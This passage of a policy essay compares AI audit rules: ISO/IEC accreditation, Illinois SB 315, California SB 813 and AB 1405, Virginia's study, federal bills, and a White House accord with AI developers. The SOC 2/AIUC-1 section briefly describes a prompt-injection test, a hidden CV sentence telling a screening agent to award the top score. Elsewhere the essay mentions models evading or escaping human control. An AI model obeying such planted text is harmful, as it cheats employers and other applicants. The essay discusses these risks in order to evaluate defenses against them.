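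California will soon face a version of this problem. Its SB 813, one of the laws described below, requires the state to convene working groups on standards, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The state has to consult consumer, labour and civil society organisations only "as appropriate", and the law does not guarantee a place for anyone representing the people whom AI systems reject.

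### Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006

Anyone can set up a business that issues certificates, so accreditation has another body assess the certifier. For ISO/IEC 42001, the vendor's staff run its AI management system and a certifier audits that system. An accreditation body, usually a national one, assesses the certifier by examining its procedures and records and watching some of its auditors at work.

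ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certifiers of AI management systems. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for certifiers of management systems in general, which contains the basic rules on impartiality. A certifier should not audit a management system it helped to design, and normally has to wait two years after any consultancy. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements on knowledge of AI and audit time. The time requirements matter because a certifier competing on price has a reason to send one person for two days when the job needs two people for a week.

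Accreditation shows that a certifier can audit a management system, but not that it can find faults in a model, which takes different skills and is not part of the certifier's job. A firm could be accredited for information security but not for AI, so a buyer should check what the accreditation covers. ISO/IEC 42001 itself also sets no minimum for accuracy or fairness, and accreditation cannot make up for that.

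### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois became the first American state to require frontier developers to hire outside auditors when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit requirement as a significant step beyond the earlier laws of California and New York. The Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

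The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "large frontier developers" to retain an auditor every year. These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later.

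The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's main section. Under that section, the developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it defines dangerous capabilities, protects its model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. It must then follow the framework, publish a report with each new model, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

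The legislature chose the subjects, but the developer writes most of the criterion it is audited against. One developer might promise to delay any model that gives amateurs substantial help with biological weapons, another might promise only to review such a model, and both could pass. The developer can also amend its framework without anyone's approval if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A clean report would therefore show that the developer kept its promises, but not that its models are safe. The audit is still worth having because a company will find it harder to ignore its promises if it has to pay someone to check them.

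The act's definition of catastrophic risk also limits what the auditor looks for. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, through weapons, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. It excludes other large-scale harms, such as a model wrongly rejecting a million job applicants.

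An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the act's definitions do not include "financial interest". A firm that earns more from advising a developer than from auditing it might argue that an ordinary contract is not a financial interest.

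The provisions on access are stronger. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor must report any material departures from the act's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls, disclose conflicts of interest and describe the information reviewed. That description lets readers distinguish an audit based on interviews and test records from one based on policy documents.

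Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. Under the audit provisions, even the state's Attorney General receives a redacted copy, which is odd because the Attorney General enforces the act and may need the passages the developer removed. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments. Those sums are small for companies of this size, so a damaging report is probably the greater threat.

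Illinois closely followed the definitions and structure of the Californian and New York laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach called "reverse federalism". A single set of rules would save OpenAI money, but it would also make audits easier to compare. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that Illinois also reserved AI regulation to the state, which may disadvantage job applicants by preventing Chicago from copying New York City's law on hiring tools.

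### California's designated and registered auditors

California already required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. In September 2026 it passed two laws about auditors, neither of which requires a company to commission an audit.

SB 813 creates an official status for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI. By 1 January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for this status and the procedure for suspending or withdrawing it. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest, and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay the organisation at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result.

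The law contains no standard for AI systems themselves. Each applicant tells the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the June version of the bill would have had a new commission write minimum standards, based on existing law, and "advanced" standards for systems that went substantially further. The legislature dropped both. As a result, two designated organisations could test the same chatbot in different ways, and a company could choose the one it expected to be more lenient.

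A company might volunteer for an assessment to reassure customers or to prepare for a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive. This is a sensible compromise, because a full legal shield would have made a lenient auditor very valuable to a company expecting to be sued. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* names the bill's sponsor as Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI.

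AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law on AI. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering. Auditors must give the state a list of the laws they audit against, their accreditations and their procedures, but they don't have to pass an examination. The state will publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

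The rules on conduct are more demanding. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not evaluate their own work, such as a control they designed for the client. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject while working for the client in the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe what they did not assess and any material gaps in their access. This last requirement is especially useful because readers otherwise cannot tell whether an auditor
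found no problem or did not check for one.

Before passing the bill, legislators also relaxed a rule that would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and accept the client's offer days later.

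The law also treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and reporting if they follow their own profession's standards and their report covers the required subject matter. The state refers complaints about them to the California Board of Accountancy. This avoids duplication, because accountants have a much older system of professional discipline than AI auditors, but it also gives accounting firms an advantage over small technical firms that have to learn a new set of rules. The board will need people who understand AI to judge whether an accountant tested a model competently.

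The registry's main weakness is enforcement. The agency may investigate an auditor after receiving a report of misconduct, but the law does not require routine inspections. New York City's department also relied on complaints at first, and received almost none about hiring tools. California may do better because people inside audit firms are more likely to know of misconduct than job applicants are, and AB 1405 protects employees who report it.

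Business groups and campaigners disagreed about whether the registry came too early. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier draft "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. She thought a registry without such standards would lead to questionable audits and distrust. The Transparency Coalition's chief executive said at the same hearing that third-party auditors could build public confidence in AI, as audited accounts do for businesses. The Chamber's objection is serious, even though it represents companies that might later have to pay for audits. Customers will be able to learn from the registry who an auditor is and how to complain, but very little about whether the auditor is any good.

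MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who sees the two laws as preparation for later audit requirements. California's proposed Assure Act is still a bill and imposes no duties.

### Virginia's study and the bills in Congress

Virginia has not yet decided whether to regulate auditors. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study whether the state should create a framework for verification organisations. The bill took effect on 1 July 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). If the commission favours a framework, it must also consider whether licensing would be practical, according to BillTrack50's summary of an earlier version. The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) sets aside $25,000 for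 the study, too little for much original research.

The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) defines the subject as adherence to best practices for preventing "personal injury and property damage". Shortlisting software that unfairly rejects an applicant normally causes neither, so it could fall outside any licensing scheme that Virginia bases on that definition.

| Law | What the auditor examines | Criterion | Who may do the work |
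|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A large frontier developer's compliance, every year from 2028 | The act and the developer's own framework | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer |
| California SB 813 | An AI system or model, if a company asks | Metrics and methods that the organisation proposes | Organisations designated by the state; criteria due by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Controls that a company needs to comply with state law on AI | The relevant law, using recognised industry standards where they exist | Registered auditors only, from 2029 |
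| Virginia HB 797 | Nothing yet | The study considers standards against injury and property damage | Undecided |

Members of Congress are considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations to do the testing. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models against government safety standards. It would therefore define both what standards a model must meet and who is fit to judge it, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its verification organisations could face the same problem as California's.

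### The White House accord

The Trump administration has relied on promises from AI developers. On 29 September 2026 it released an accord in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check whether those controls work. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report describing the accord as nonbinding.

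The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| The appointment of an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
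| A public plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Internal rules setting the least that these controls must achieve | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

The companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls those auditors are meant to check. An auditor could spend that month studying the company. It could also help write the standards and then judge the company against them, which California's new rules would forbid in the audits they cover. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December commitment by signing a contract with an auditor, even if no audit took place.

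The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means, so one company might hire specialists with access to unreleased models while another hires a consultancy that spends two weeks reading its policies. Because the accord accepts evaluators as well as auditors, Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to count their existing embedded evaluators. However, a team investigating one risk would not necessarily check all of a company's controls.

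Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises this omission. She argues that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and that customers might mistake a favourable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods and independent checks on the quality of their work. She also warns that if assurance becomes too expensive, small developers will have to do without it.

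Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on qualifications would probably bring it customers and keep out some competitors. Fortune, which published the article, discloses this. Her description of the gap is still correct, and anyone can check it against the accord. Her suggested remedies call for more caution, especially accreditation, because Schellman already has it. A small research group excellent at finding dangerous behaviour in models might not be able to afford the paperwork for accreditation. Desai herself says that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each bring skills the other lacks.

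### What SOC 2 and AIUC-1 test together

Desai's example of progress is a joint offering from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It combines SOC 2, a type of report that business customers already know, with AIUC-1, a newer certification for AI agents.

In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant checks a service provider's controls over its systems and its customers' data. The examination always covers security, and the provider can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the reliability of its processing. The accountant may check only that the controls are well designed, or also that they worked over a period of months. For the shortlisting tool, the accountant might check whether former employees can still log in and read applicants' files, but would not test whether the tool's scores are fair or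 sensible.

AIUC-1 adds technical tests of the agent itself. Testers try to make it leak data, produce harmful or false answers, or take actions that its user did not authorise. If the vendor used an AI agent to read applications, a tester might hide a sentence in a CV telling the agent to give the applicant the highest score. A SOC 2 audit could miss this weakness, because the attacker needs no password and breaks no access rule. Testers repeat the tests every quarter, which suits frequently changing software better than a yearly audit.

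The pairing sensibly addresses the complaint that auditors of organisations and testers of systems work separately. However, it is aimed mainly at businesses worried about buying an unreliable or insecure agent, and applicants have other concerns. A tool could resist every hidden instruction and still shortlist people over 50 at half the rate of younger ones. The organisations behind the offering also gain from its success. AICPA's members perform SOC 2 examinations, AIUC sells insurance for AI agents, and Schellman provides the kind of service that Desai recommends. AIUC's interest is partly healthy, since an insurer that certifies bad agents may have to pay for the damage, but it will care most about harms that lead to claims, which rejected applicants rarely make.

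### Standards that come too early, and audits without any

An early standard can lock in weak practice. Companies train staff and buy software to meet it, auditors build a business on checking it, and all of them have a reason to resist changes. A company that passes also has less reason to do more. Canada's scored questionnaire has this effect on a small scale because it sets a single threshold for mitigation points. Early standards are more dangerous for frontier models, since a test that is difficult this year may be trivial for next year's models or irrelevant to whatever makes those models dangerous.

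Without shared standards, audits are hard to compare. If the six companies that signed the accord each publish an audit report in 2027, and one report is much more critical than the rest, readers will not know whether that company is worse or its auditor more thorough. The companies will see which auditor was most critical and can avoid it next time. A careful company gets little credit for hiring a demanding auditor, because outsiders cannot distinguish its report from a lenient one.

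Supporters of AI audits often cite financial auditing, but its history does not settle the matter. Accountants had audited American companies for decades before the profession adopted its first formal statement on auditing procedure in 1939, after the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have faked much of its inventory. So auditors can learn from practice before anyone writes the rules, but some of the lessons came from failures that lost investors money. The Transparency Coalition cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's accounting firm, to show that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. But Andersen approved Enron's books even though it had detailed standards to follow and a reputation to lose. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect audit firms, and California's registry has no equivalent.

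The Transparency Coalition commented on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified for the Californian ones, so it is not neutral about these laws. Its comparison is still useful, as long as people copy the inspections as well as the signatures.

Legislators can reduce both dangers by standardising what auditors must disclose before standardising what AI systems must achieve. Auditors of any AI system can already state what they covered, what evidence they saw, what the company refused to provide, who paid them and what other business they have with the company. These requirements will not go out of date when the models change. Readers still could not fully compare six frontier audits, but they could see that one team had examined unreleased models and another had read policy documents. California and Illinois require much of this information, and the signatories of the accord could publish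 it in January without waiting for a law.

Requirements for results should come sooner where people already know how to measure the harm. A pass mark for whether a frontier model would try to escape human control would be mostly guesswork for now, so any early one should expire after a year or two unless renewed. Selection rates are easy to calculate, so New York could add age to its required comparisons now and require employers with a low ratio to explain the cause and what they will change. Some explanations might still be poor, but employers would have to publish them alongside the figures for applicants over 50.
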